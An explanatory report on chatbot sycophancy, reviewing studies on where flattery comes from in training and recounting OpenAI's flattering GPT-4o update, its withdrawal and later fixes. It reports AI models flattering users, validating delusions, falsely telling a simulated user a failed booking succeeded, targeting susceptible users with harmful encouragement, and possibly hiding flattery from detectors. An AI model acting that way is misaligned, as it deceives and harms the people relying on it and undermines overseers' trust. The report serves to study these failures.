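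Participants rated the sycophantic responses 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, a difference of about half a point on a seven-point scale in the live conversations. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would return to it. The flattery made people surer that they had been right, by 25 per cent in the live conversations and by 43 and 62 per cent in the imagined ones. It also made them 10 to 28 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

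A company that trained on these ratings, or released the version with better retention, would have chosen the flattering model either way. Participants would not have warned the company about the flattery, since they often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may come from a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for flattery. This hardly matters for training, which depends only on the size of the difference. A more important limitation is that Cheng and colleagues recorded what people said they would do after a single exchange. The experiments could not detect whether people tire of a flatterer over several months.

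Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the problem is the delay between advice and its results. Users rate a response within seconds, but the results of advice about a marriage or a career may take months to appear, and the company rarely sees them. Training therefore optimizes for the plentiful ratings and ignores the outcomes. They want AI companies to offer at least one optional mode trained on later outcomes, such as whether people regret a decision or make progress towards their goals. Users could choose whether the assistant should carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them. Training on outcomes would reduce the reward for flattery if the outcomes could be measured, but it would provide far less data. It would also depend on people's own reports, and people may not report regret if a chatbot has persuaded them that they were right.

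### Where the flattery starts

In the formula, a response's probability after training depends on both its starting probability and its reward. Shapira and colleagues focus on the reward. But if the starting model already flatters people most of the time, training on user approval may explain less of the flattery.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested this on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small models whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. They ran three benchmarks on each version. The first measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The second measured how often it agreed with the user's stated opinions, where 50 per cent would be neutral. The third covered personal advice and counted responses that validated the user emotionally, avoided direct guidance or accepted a doubtful premise.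 The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses after pre-training, after supervised fine-tuning and after training on preferences.

| Model | Abandons a correct answer | Agrees with user's opinions | Flatters in personal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 65.9 → 53.4 → 48.0 | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.8 | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.2 |
| OLMo 3 | 78.4 → 60.5 → 63.8 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 81.8 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 87.9 |
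| Tülu 3 | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.1 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 92.0 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 73.7 |

Training on preferences increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In all nine, the model's score before that training was already at least 92 per cent of its later score. The largest late increase, 11.7 points on the opinion benchmark, came when OLMo 3 went through a further stage that rewarded answers a computer could check and involved no human approval.

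Yang and colleagues also examined the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponded to agreeing with the user, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. Fine-tuning examples and preference examples scored about the same on average, but the models had seen between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all fine-tuning datasets. The researchers conclude that developers' choices of training data may be more to blame than users' preferences.

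The benchmark results are good evidence that fine-tuning can make a model sycophantic before anyone rates its answers, but weaker evidence that training on preferences does little harm. Tülu 3's rise from 84.8 to 92.0 per cent on the opinion benchmark doubles the odds of agreement, from about 5.6 to 11.5. In all three models, the preferred responses also activated the sycophantic direction more than the rejected ones did. Much of the fine-tuning data came from larger commercial models that had themselves been trained on preferences, so human approval may have shaped the examples that the small models learned from. These models also weren't trained the way the worked example describes, with a company giving growing weight to ratings from its own users.

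In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined which responses raters prefer. They objected that many tests count all agreement as sycophancy, even though a chatbot should agree with people who are right. Their grader therefore assessed whether the user's claim was valid before assessing how far the response agreed with it. They applied the grader to three public datasets of human preferences. They then took the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable response and subtracted the share in which raters preferred the less agreeable one.

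The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected from paid workers, and 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from competing models. It was 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which gathered ratings from people in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. The researchers call the preference for agreement weak and note that it is often strongest where agreement is appropriate.

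When users made invalid moral claims or misjudged their dealings with other people, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, compared with 14.2 points for valid factual claims. Community Alignment's raters favoured the less agreeable response to the invalid moral claims by 2.3 points. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that ratings would be more biased towards agreement when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person shares the prompt's mistakes. The contrast between the two datasets is consistent with this, although they differ in many other ways. If the conjecture is right, thumbs-up clicks are an especially risky signal because they come from the person who wrote the prompt.

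Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a model on the judgements of another AI model rather than on human preferences. They selected 20 attractive values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, and had an AI model turn each into marking instructions. Some instructions openly rewarded agreement, such as those for social harmony, which favoured avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps of training on instructions that emphasised these values, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of tests, compared with 36.9 per cent when the instructions emphasised the opposite values. The gap was small but had grown steadily, from 0.3 points after 10 steps. Twenty values picked at random had mixed effects. A company can therefore train a model to flatter people without using any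 user feedback, if its marking instructions define values such as supportiveness carelessly.

These three studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases sycophancy if the reward favours agreement, and find that it does on a minority of factual prompts. Such training should make some models more sycophantic and others less, as Yang and colleagues observed. The studies differ on how much of the flattery in released chatbots comes from human preferences, and so on where developers should intervene. Yang and colleagues would start with the data for pre-training and fine-tuning. The penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose would not remove flattery learned from that data, because it only stops the last stage of training from adding more.

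The dispute is hard to settle because researchers measure sycophancy differently. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five ways of measuring it in the studies they reviewed, none of which tested whether people perceived the responses as sycophantic. The personal-advice benchmark that Yang and colleagues used counts emotional validation as sycophantic, while Meta's grader counts agreement only when the user's claim does not deserve it. A chatbot that comforts a grieving person could therefore score badly on the benchmark but well with Meta's grader.

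### Training for warmth

Training a model to sound warm can also teach it to flatter users. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten responses and compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

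The warm models made more mistakes on all four kinds of question. Their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and the largest increase was 8.6 points on medical questions. The difference grew to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, and to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad.

Several checks suggest that warmth was responsible. When the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same responses, accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The warm models gave shorter answers, but controlling for length reduced the average difference only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The warm models had not become less capable in general, either. They refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and, apart from a decline in the smallest model on one test, did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer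 who relied on such tests would not have noticed the problem.

Ibrahim and colleagues used no user ratings, so their experiment supports the view that sycophancy can come from fine-tuning alone. They suggest that models may learn to associate kindness with agreement from human writing, in which people who are being kind often avoid contradicting one another. But if ratings show that users prefer a friendly manner, a developer may train for it in good faith and get extra agreement as a side effect.

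Making a flattering chatbot sound colder would probably not protect its users. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic advice affected people's judgement about as much when it was written in a neutral, machine-like style as in a warm one.

### Flattering only the users who reward it

The formula applies to each prompt separately, and a prompt can contain information about the user. A model can therefore learn to flatter users who reward flattery and be candid with everyone else. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows this in a simulation.

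They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and had other AI models play the users and give each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the ratings. Within a few rounds, it had learned harmful ways of earning approval. When a simulated user wanted to take drugs or commit violence and rewarded encouragement, the model encouraged them. When a flight booking failed because of a software error, the model told the user that the booking had succeeded, since the user could not see the error and gave better ratings to good news. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead.

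The researchers then divided the users in the therapy conversations into two groups. The background information described one group as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and only this group rewarded harmful encouragement, while the other users were independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when the first group made up 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, but behaved properly with everyone else.

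A low average rate of flattery can hide a high rate among a small group of users. In the worked example, 2 per cent of users rate flattery 0.8 above candour, the other 98 per cent rate it 0.6 below, as the main reward does, and user ratings have a weight of 0.7. After training, the model flatters the small group 63 per cent of the time and everyone else about 1 per cent of the time. Overall flattery falls from 20 per cent to about 2.5 per cent, so a developer who tracked only the overall rate would think that training had nearly eliminated flattery.

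Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the harmful behaviour that Williams and colleagues had produced. When the researchers added ordinary safety examples to the training, the model scored better on safety tests, but the harmful behaviour decreased little. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, though in some cases the model learned subtler manipulation instead, much as subtle flattery increases in the earlier example because the detector misses it.

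The lesson was unusually easy to learn in the simulation because the susceptible users had descriptions that marked them as susceptible, and they reliably rewarded bad advice. Real users show less obvious signs of susceptibility and rate few of their conversations. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication with real users, but later work has shown that commercial models respond differently to different people. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found inappropriate agreement in 34.2 per cent of responses to users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0 per cent for users who seemed open to it. Placing a short profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by a further 7 points on average.

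Those tests did not show that user ratings caused the difference, and unlike the model in the booking simulation, the models did not lie about what they had done. The effect of the profile also ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A chatbot can evidently have information about its user without becoming much more agreeable, so developers who give their models a memory of past conversations may be able to limit the harm.

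## Why did OpenAI release a flattering GPT-4o, and how was it withdrawn?

In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on users' ratings to the training of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for an investigation published in November 2025, and some of them described parts of the decision that OpenAI had left out.

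### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. In its release notes, the company mentioned better problem-solving in science and mathematics, a change in when the model saved memories, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive in conversation. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the model's intelligence and personality had both improved.

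Users began complaining at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, New York Times). Another asked whether they were one of the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and ChatGPT answered that they might be closer to that than they realised (*Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, To Vima, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal). In a more worrying example, a user reported stopping their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth (Georgetown Law, 2025, *Tech Brief*).

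Over the weekend, OpenAI watched how people used the new version and reacted to it. On Sunday 27 April, Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic and annoying, and promised some fixes that day and others that week, as reported in Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025).

Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, gives the wording before and after, as extracted by a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator. The old prompt instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The new one instructed it to be warm but honest, and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The wording depends on Pliny's account, but Aidan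 McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said publicly that the original system message had unintended effects.

On Monday 28 April OpenAI began replacing the new model with the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Fortune reported that Altman said on Tuesday that free users had the older version and paying users would probably get it later that day. OpenAI published a short explanation the same day and a much more detailed one on Friday 2 May.

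### What changed in training

In its short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to "short-term feedback" and too little to how people's relationship with ChatGPT develops over time. In a more specific account on 2 May, OpenAI explained that it prepares an update by testing many small adjustments to training separately and then combining them in one model. The GPT‑4o update combined new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself.

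One of the changes was the reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. Memory also made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

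Testing each change separately can easily miss a problem of this kind. If flattery grows only once the weight on user approval passes a threshold, as in the earlier worked example, two changes may each stay below the threshold but exceed it together. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns that adding a new signal can undo an earlier fix. The engineers who added the thumbs signal may not have thought of the main reward as a protection against flattery.

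It is less clear how new the influence of user approval was. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, and the developer Simon Willison both understood the May account to mean that OpenAI had never before used thumbs data as a reward. This surprised Willison, because the company had been collecting the clicks for years. Yet in April OpenAI had described thumbs feedback as a normal part of how it taught its models. People involved in the training also told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. If so, user approval had shaped the model before OpenAI added the thumbs signal, and removing that signal would not remove all the pressure towards flattery.

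OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. It did not publish the weights on its rewards or any results from retraining the model with one change removed at a time. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs signal and how much from the other changes or the system prompt.

### What each review found

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. The first was its offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts. These covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results were generally good, including on behaviour. But none of the evaluations used in launch decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

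Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. According to the company, the testers did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

The safety evaluations mainly tested how the model might help a malicious user and how it answered high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI did not publish the results for this update, but they evidently did not prevent its release. Testing whether a model will help someone make a weapon reveals little about whether it will praise a bad business plan. OpenAI also had some tests for deception and invented facts, but used them more to track progress than to block a release.

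Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users, comparing versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new model.

OpenAI should have given this result less weight, since it was using users' approval to check a model it had just trained to earn users' approval. The testers' impressions were more independent evidence, because nobody had trained the model to please them.

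OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back a model with good test results because some testers felt uneasy. It released the model, citing users' positive response, but on 2 May said that decision was "the wrong call".

Users' preferences had been enough to justify a release before. In August 2024, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that users tended to prefer, but admitted in the release notes that it could not say exactly how the responses differed. It described measuring such changes as a research problem in its own right. Eight months later, the company could reliably find out whether people liked a new personality but still had trouble finding out what they liked about it.

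### What employees told the New York Times

Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues objected because they were used to judging their work by whether it impressed people as research. By April 2025, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

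For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and selected a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH performed best in the A/B test. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then said that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

The table compares this version of events with OpenAI's.

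| Subject | OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| Cause in training | Several changes together weakened the main reward signal, and the thumbs signal probably contributed | Training gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked |
| A/B test | Users liked the model | Users preferred HH and were more likely to return daily (four unnamed employees) |
| Testers' objection | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but did not explicitly flag sycophancy | The Model Behavior team felt that HH was off (one unnamed member) and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy (three unnamed employees) |
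| Reason for release | Positive signals from users | Performance metrics outweighed the testers' impressions |
| Version restored | An earlier version with more balanced behaviour | GG, a version from March that was also sycophantic |

The accounts agree on the most important facts, and OpenAI has admitted all of them, so none depends on anonymous sources. OpenAI trained the model too heavily on user approval and had no launch test for sycophancy. People whose job was to judge the model's behaviour objected, but OpenAI released it because its metrics were good.

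The accounts from OpenAI and the Times differ most on how clear the objection was. If the team had a Slack channel about sycophancy before the release, its members had identified the problem as sycophancy rather than just sensing that something was wrong. Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI was describing what testers flagged during hands-on testing, and the same people may have been more explicit among themselves. The company also acknowledged that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The Times gives no date for the channel, though its place in the story implies that the team created it before the release.

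OpenAI mentioned "usage patterns" among the things that its A/B tests measure, but did not mention daily return. The omission matters because the company first blamed short-term feedback, and its first remedy was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A return the next day reflects a slightly longer experience than a thumbs-up, which records a reaction to one answer. If the four employees are right, daily return also favoured HH, so replacing thumbs-up ratings with return visits would have repeated the mistake over a longer period.

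### A missing test or an overruled warning?

Perhaps OpenAI failed to measure the right thing. Steven Adler, who once led the company's tests for dangerous capabilities, writes in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that OpenAI "hadn't run the right tests" and therefore did not know that its model's behavior went against the company's own goals. The testers had only an impression to weigh against a series of good results, and most managers would find it hard to delay a release on that basis. OpenAI also withdrew HH within days, even though it had apparently led people to return more often. A company that cared only about daily use would have had reason to wait and see whether the complaints faded.

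But the test was missing partly because of the company's priorities. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already instructed them not to be sycophantic. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI had tracked how often people used ChatGPT since early 2023, but more than two years later it still had no launch test for sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was working on one, but nobody had treated it as urgent enough to finish before the release.

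OpenAI knew that some testers were uneasy and that users were pleased, and it chose to act on the users' response. The missing test does not explain that decision, because OpenAI could have delayed the release for a week and asked the testers to work out what was bothering them. Reading 50 replies to people who had shared a poor idea might have been enough.

Still, the evidence does not show that managers released a version they believed to be harmful in order to increase use. No employee quoted by the Times makes that accusation. A product team can sincerely regard approval and return visits as signs of quality. An OpenAI spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told the paper that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits also help a company that needs to justify its valuation show that it is growing. The Wall Street Journal's sources said people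 inside OpenAI credited GPT-4o with large increases in daily users in 2024 and 2025. When a metric is evidence of both quality and commercial success, managers can pursue it without feeling that they are putting money before users.

The release therefore most likely resulted from a combination of two causes. The lack of a test left the testers with a weak case, and the company relied too heavily on user metrics for a weak case to stop the release. Google's search managers were in a stronger position in 2019 because they could explain exactly how worse search might increase queries. OpenAI's testers had no comparable explanation for why higher approval might be a bad sign, or at least none that changed the decision.

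Internal documents could change this judgement. Google's emails became public through an antitrust trial, but outsiders know about the HH decision only from OpenAI's statements and what employees told reporters. Georgetown Law lists what OpenAI has not disclosed, including who authorised the release, which measures the company used and what scores a model needed to pass. It also notes a Financial Times report, from two weeks before the release, that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. Neither OpenAI nor the Times connects those cuts to HH, and more time for the existing tests would not have helped much if none of them measured flattery.

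### Why the withdrawal was fast

OpenAI took about two days to decide the release was a mistake and one more to reverse it. Users did much of the work of detecting the problem. The flattery was obvious, funny and easy to screenshot, so people who disliked it could show others.

The size of the release also made a small share of unhappy users visible. OpenAI had about 500 million weekly users. If one person in 10,000 disliked the flattery enough to complain in public, a test on 100,000 people would produce about 10 complaints, which a company could easily overlook among good average scores. A release to everyone would produce about 50,000. The complaint rate and test size are invented, but they show how the same model could do well in an A/B test and cause an uproar a few days later without the average user changing their mind.

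People in a small test also see only their own conversations, so someone whose essay ChatGPT calls brilliant may believe it. After the full release, users could see that ChatGPT gave similar praise to other people's essays and to soggy cereal.

OpenAI was able to act quickly because it could restore a working older version without first finding the training change responsible, retraining the model and testing the result. Instructions alone would probably not have fixed the problem. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), pointed out that sycophancy learned in training becomes part of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses, and that a prompt cannot switch it off. On Monday, while the rollback was in progress, the ChatGPT teams met in an improvised war room to look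 for the cause.

### Why it was only partial

OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March that it had introduced as more intuitive and collaborative, with a clearer style and fewer emojis. But GG was among "the last couple of" updates that Altman admitted had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's progress in mathematics, science and coding. The Wall Street Journal also reported that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback.

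OpenAI later confirmed part of this in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on the model that succeeded GPT-4o. The company wrote that it had withdrawn the new version of GPT-4o and changed the system prompt of the older version, which stayed in use. It added that system prompts affect a model's behaviour less than further training does. OpenAI had therefore used the weaker of these two methods on the older version.

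Later measurements suggest that a good deal of flattery remained. In August 2025, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 on OpenAI's own sycophancy test, where lower is better, and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75 per cent among paying users.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference without relying on OpenAI. The researchers had another AI model play a user who was drifting into delusions or conspiracy theories, and research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT for 20 turns in each of 14 scenarios. After allowing for severity, the research assistants recorded about three times as much harmful behaviour from GPT-4o as from GPT-5, counting flattery, escalation, support for delusions and bad advice. Neither comparison shows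 how sycophantic GG was in May, because OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o in the meantime.

The problem may also be older than GG. In March, Altman and other leaders received a surprising number of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Since GG appeared only on 27 March, some of these people had probably been talking to an earlier version.

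The crisis ended even though ChatGPT still flattered users, because the public complaints were about a sudden change. Restoring GG reversed that change and returned people to a level of flattery they had lived with for a month. OpenAI could have reduced the flattery further by restoring an older model, but this would have made ChatGPT worse at coding and mathematics. OpenAI's tests could measure that decline but not the reduction in flattery.

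### What OpenAI promised

In its first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to steer the model away from sycophancy through training and system prompts, and to let more people test models before release. It also planned to let users choose between several default personalities. The account of 2 May contained more specific changes to the launch process:

- Someone would have to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and problems with its honesty, reliability or personality could block the launch even if the A/B results were good.
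- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the launch process, and OpenAI would improve its other offline evaluations and its A/B tests.
- Testers' impressions would count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- OpenAI would check more thoroughly whether its models followed the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

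OpenAI also said that it had been slow to recognise how many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that such use would become a larger part of its safety work.

The power to block a launch is the most important of these promises because it applies directly to the decision to release a model. Under the new rule, the testers' objection to HH could have stopped the release even without a number to support it. Mowshowitz would go further and give the testers a formal veto, requiring managers to persuade them before launching. He was astonished that such concerns could not already block a launch.

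A sycophancy test would probably catch another model like HH, but only if the test resembles real use. Kirgis and colleagues also tested GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, using a version that the company describes as suitable for studying ChatGPT's behaviour. It showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour there as in ChatGPT. GPT-5 showed more harmful behaviour in ChatGPT than through the API, but the difference was smaller. Testing a model outside the product can therefore overstate or understate how harmfully it behaves in the product.

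Tests for known faults also don't catch new ones. Mowshowitz wants a test for every rule in the Model Spec and a deliberate effort to imagine failures that nobody has seen yet. Adler also warned Goldman that training against sycophancy might only teach a model to avoid it when people would notice, as in the earlier example of the imperfect detector.

Mowshowitz considered the use of thumbs data as a reward the root of the problem, and OpenAI did not promise to stop it. A thumbs-down can reveal a real mistake, so OpenAI did not need to give up the data entirely, but it stated no limit on how much influence users' approval could have in future. It also did not say who would approve a model's behaviour, how serious an objection had to be to stop a launch, or whether the people responsible for ChatGPT's growth could overrule it. At the end of July 2025, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published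 only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

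## Did the correction last once usage targets returned?

OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update in a few days. To keep ChatGPT from flattering people, it then had to maintain the correction for months while it tried to attract more users and competitors tried to take them away. Obvious flattery fell a great deal, but within six months OpenAI was making ChatGPT warmer again, and some of the habits that keep people talking survived in less noticeable forms.

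### Training against flattery

OpenAI had promised to use training to steer its models away from sycophancy, and it did so with GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025. According to the model's system card, OpenAI took conversations that resembled real use, scored the model's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, much like the penalty for flattery in the earlier worked example.

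The fall of roughly two thirds described above came with this training. The slower "thinking" version of GPT-5 did slightly better than the main model on the offline test, scoring 0.040 against 0.052. The live figures came from a random sample of responses, so it is unlikely that GPT-5 had merely learned to do well on a fixed set of prompts.

OpenAI does not make clear whether it tested GPT-5 with a different grader from the one it used in training. If both graders missed the same kinds of subtle flattery, both results would look better than they should. Kirgis and colleagues got a similar result without OpenAI's graders, which suggests that most of the improvement was real.

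User approval still influenced GPT-5. The system included a router, software that sends each question to either the fast model or the thinking model. OpenAI trained the router continuously on several signals, including how often users preferred a response and when they switched models. If users preferred the more flattering model's answers, the router could learn to send that model more questions. The harm was probably small, because the two models' sycophancy scores were close.

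Other outside tests also found improvement, along with similar weaknesses. In October 2025, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, worked with psychiatrists at Stanford to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory involved, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but could not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that GPT-5 did much better in simulated crises but still faltered when people described feeling addicted to chatbots.

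A month later, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) reported the same weakness in four leading chatbots. The chatbots often responded well to a single clear message about mental health, but did much worse in long conversations like those teenagers have. They also tended to end with follow-up questions that prolonged the chat instead of directing the teenager to a person who could help.

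### Counting users in distress

After the rollback, OpenAI said that personal advice would become a larger part of its safety work. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 clinicians then helped the company write ideal responses, rate the model's answers and define what counted as a bad one. OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 3 October and added emotional reliance on the chatbot to the standard safety tests for future models.

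The company also estimated how many people showed signs of trouble. The table shows those estimates and two measures of the updated model. Clinicians compared its responses with GPT-4o's, and an automated grader compared it with the August version of GPT-5 on conversations chosen to be difficult.

| Sign of trouble | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fewer bad responses than GPT-4o (clinicians) | Responses meeting OpenAI's standard, August → October (automated) |
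|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The August scores show that a sycophancy score is a poor guide to how a model handles the worst conversations. GPT-5 had just cut sycophancy by about two thirds, yet it met OpenAI's standard in only 27 per cent of the hard conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems. OpenAI picked these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the model did much better in ordinary use. The clinicians' judgements are better evidence of the improvement than the automated scores because they came from outside the company, though pairs of clinicians agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

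With 800 million weekly users, 0.07 per cent is 560,000 people and 0.15 per cent is 1.2 million. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* gives a total of about three million, the sum of the three rows, but OpenAI warned that some people appear in more than one row.

Because the signs are rare, small detection errors can also distort the estimates. Suppose 500 people in a million show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 400 of them and wrongly flags 300 others would give a total of 700, or 0.07 per cent. It would overstate the true number by 40 per cent and miss a fifth of the people who needed help, even though it misclassified only 400 people in a million.

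None of these figures measures harm ChatGPT caused. Some people would have had a manic episode anyway, and the chatbot may have helped some of them. But mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the danger, since studies suggest 5 to 15 per cent of people are prone to delusional thinking. Those people could be vulnerable to a chatbot's constant agreement without yet showing signs that a detector would recognise.

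### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed its older models from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, which angered many users. According to Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of AI models, they complained that GPT-5 was stiff and robotic, while GPT-4o had been personable and engaging. Some felt that they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026.

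After the loudest users demanded less flattery in April, the loudest users in August wanted a more flattering model back. The two groups were probably different people, and the second may have valued GPT-4o's humour or writing style as much as its praise. But a company that relies on complaints to detect a failed proxy will get contradictory instructions.

Restoring GPT-4o also limited the benefit of GPT-5, whose lower average did not help people who chose the older model. Those people may have included many of the users most attached to GPT-4o. OpenAI reduced this risk by moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

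In mid-October, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could let ChatGPT be more like a friend again. Customers could choose personalities such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", and Altman planned to allow erotic conversations for adults. OpenAI had promised a choice of personalities after the April rollback, so offering a warmer one did not in itself undo the correction. It was still risky, because Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to sound warm can make it agree with more of users' mistakes. People who want reassurance are also more likely to choose the friendly setting.

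### Code Orange

The same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". Four employees with access to OpenAI's internal messages told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

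The episode closely resembles Google's Code Yellow, but Google's executives were worried about a shortfall in queries that might have had nothing to do with search quality, while Turley reportedly linked weak usage to the model OpenAI had just made safer. Staff who read the memo could reasonably conclude that they should make ChatGPT more appealing, and flattery is one of the easier ways to do that. The employees did not report that the memo asked for flattery or weaker safeguards.

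ChatGPT's total use kept growing. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February, and the company claimed over a billion by September. Weekly totals cannot show whether OpenAI met its daily target, let alone whether warmth contributed.

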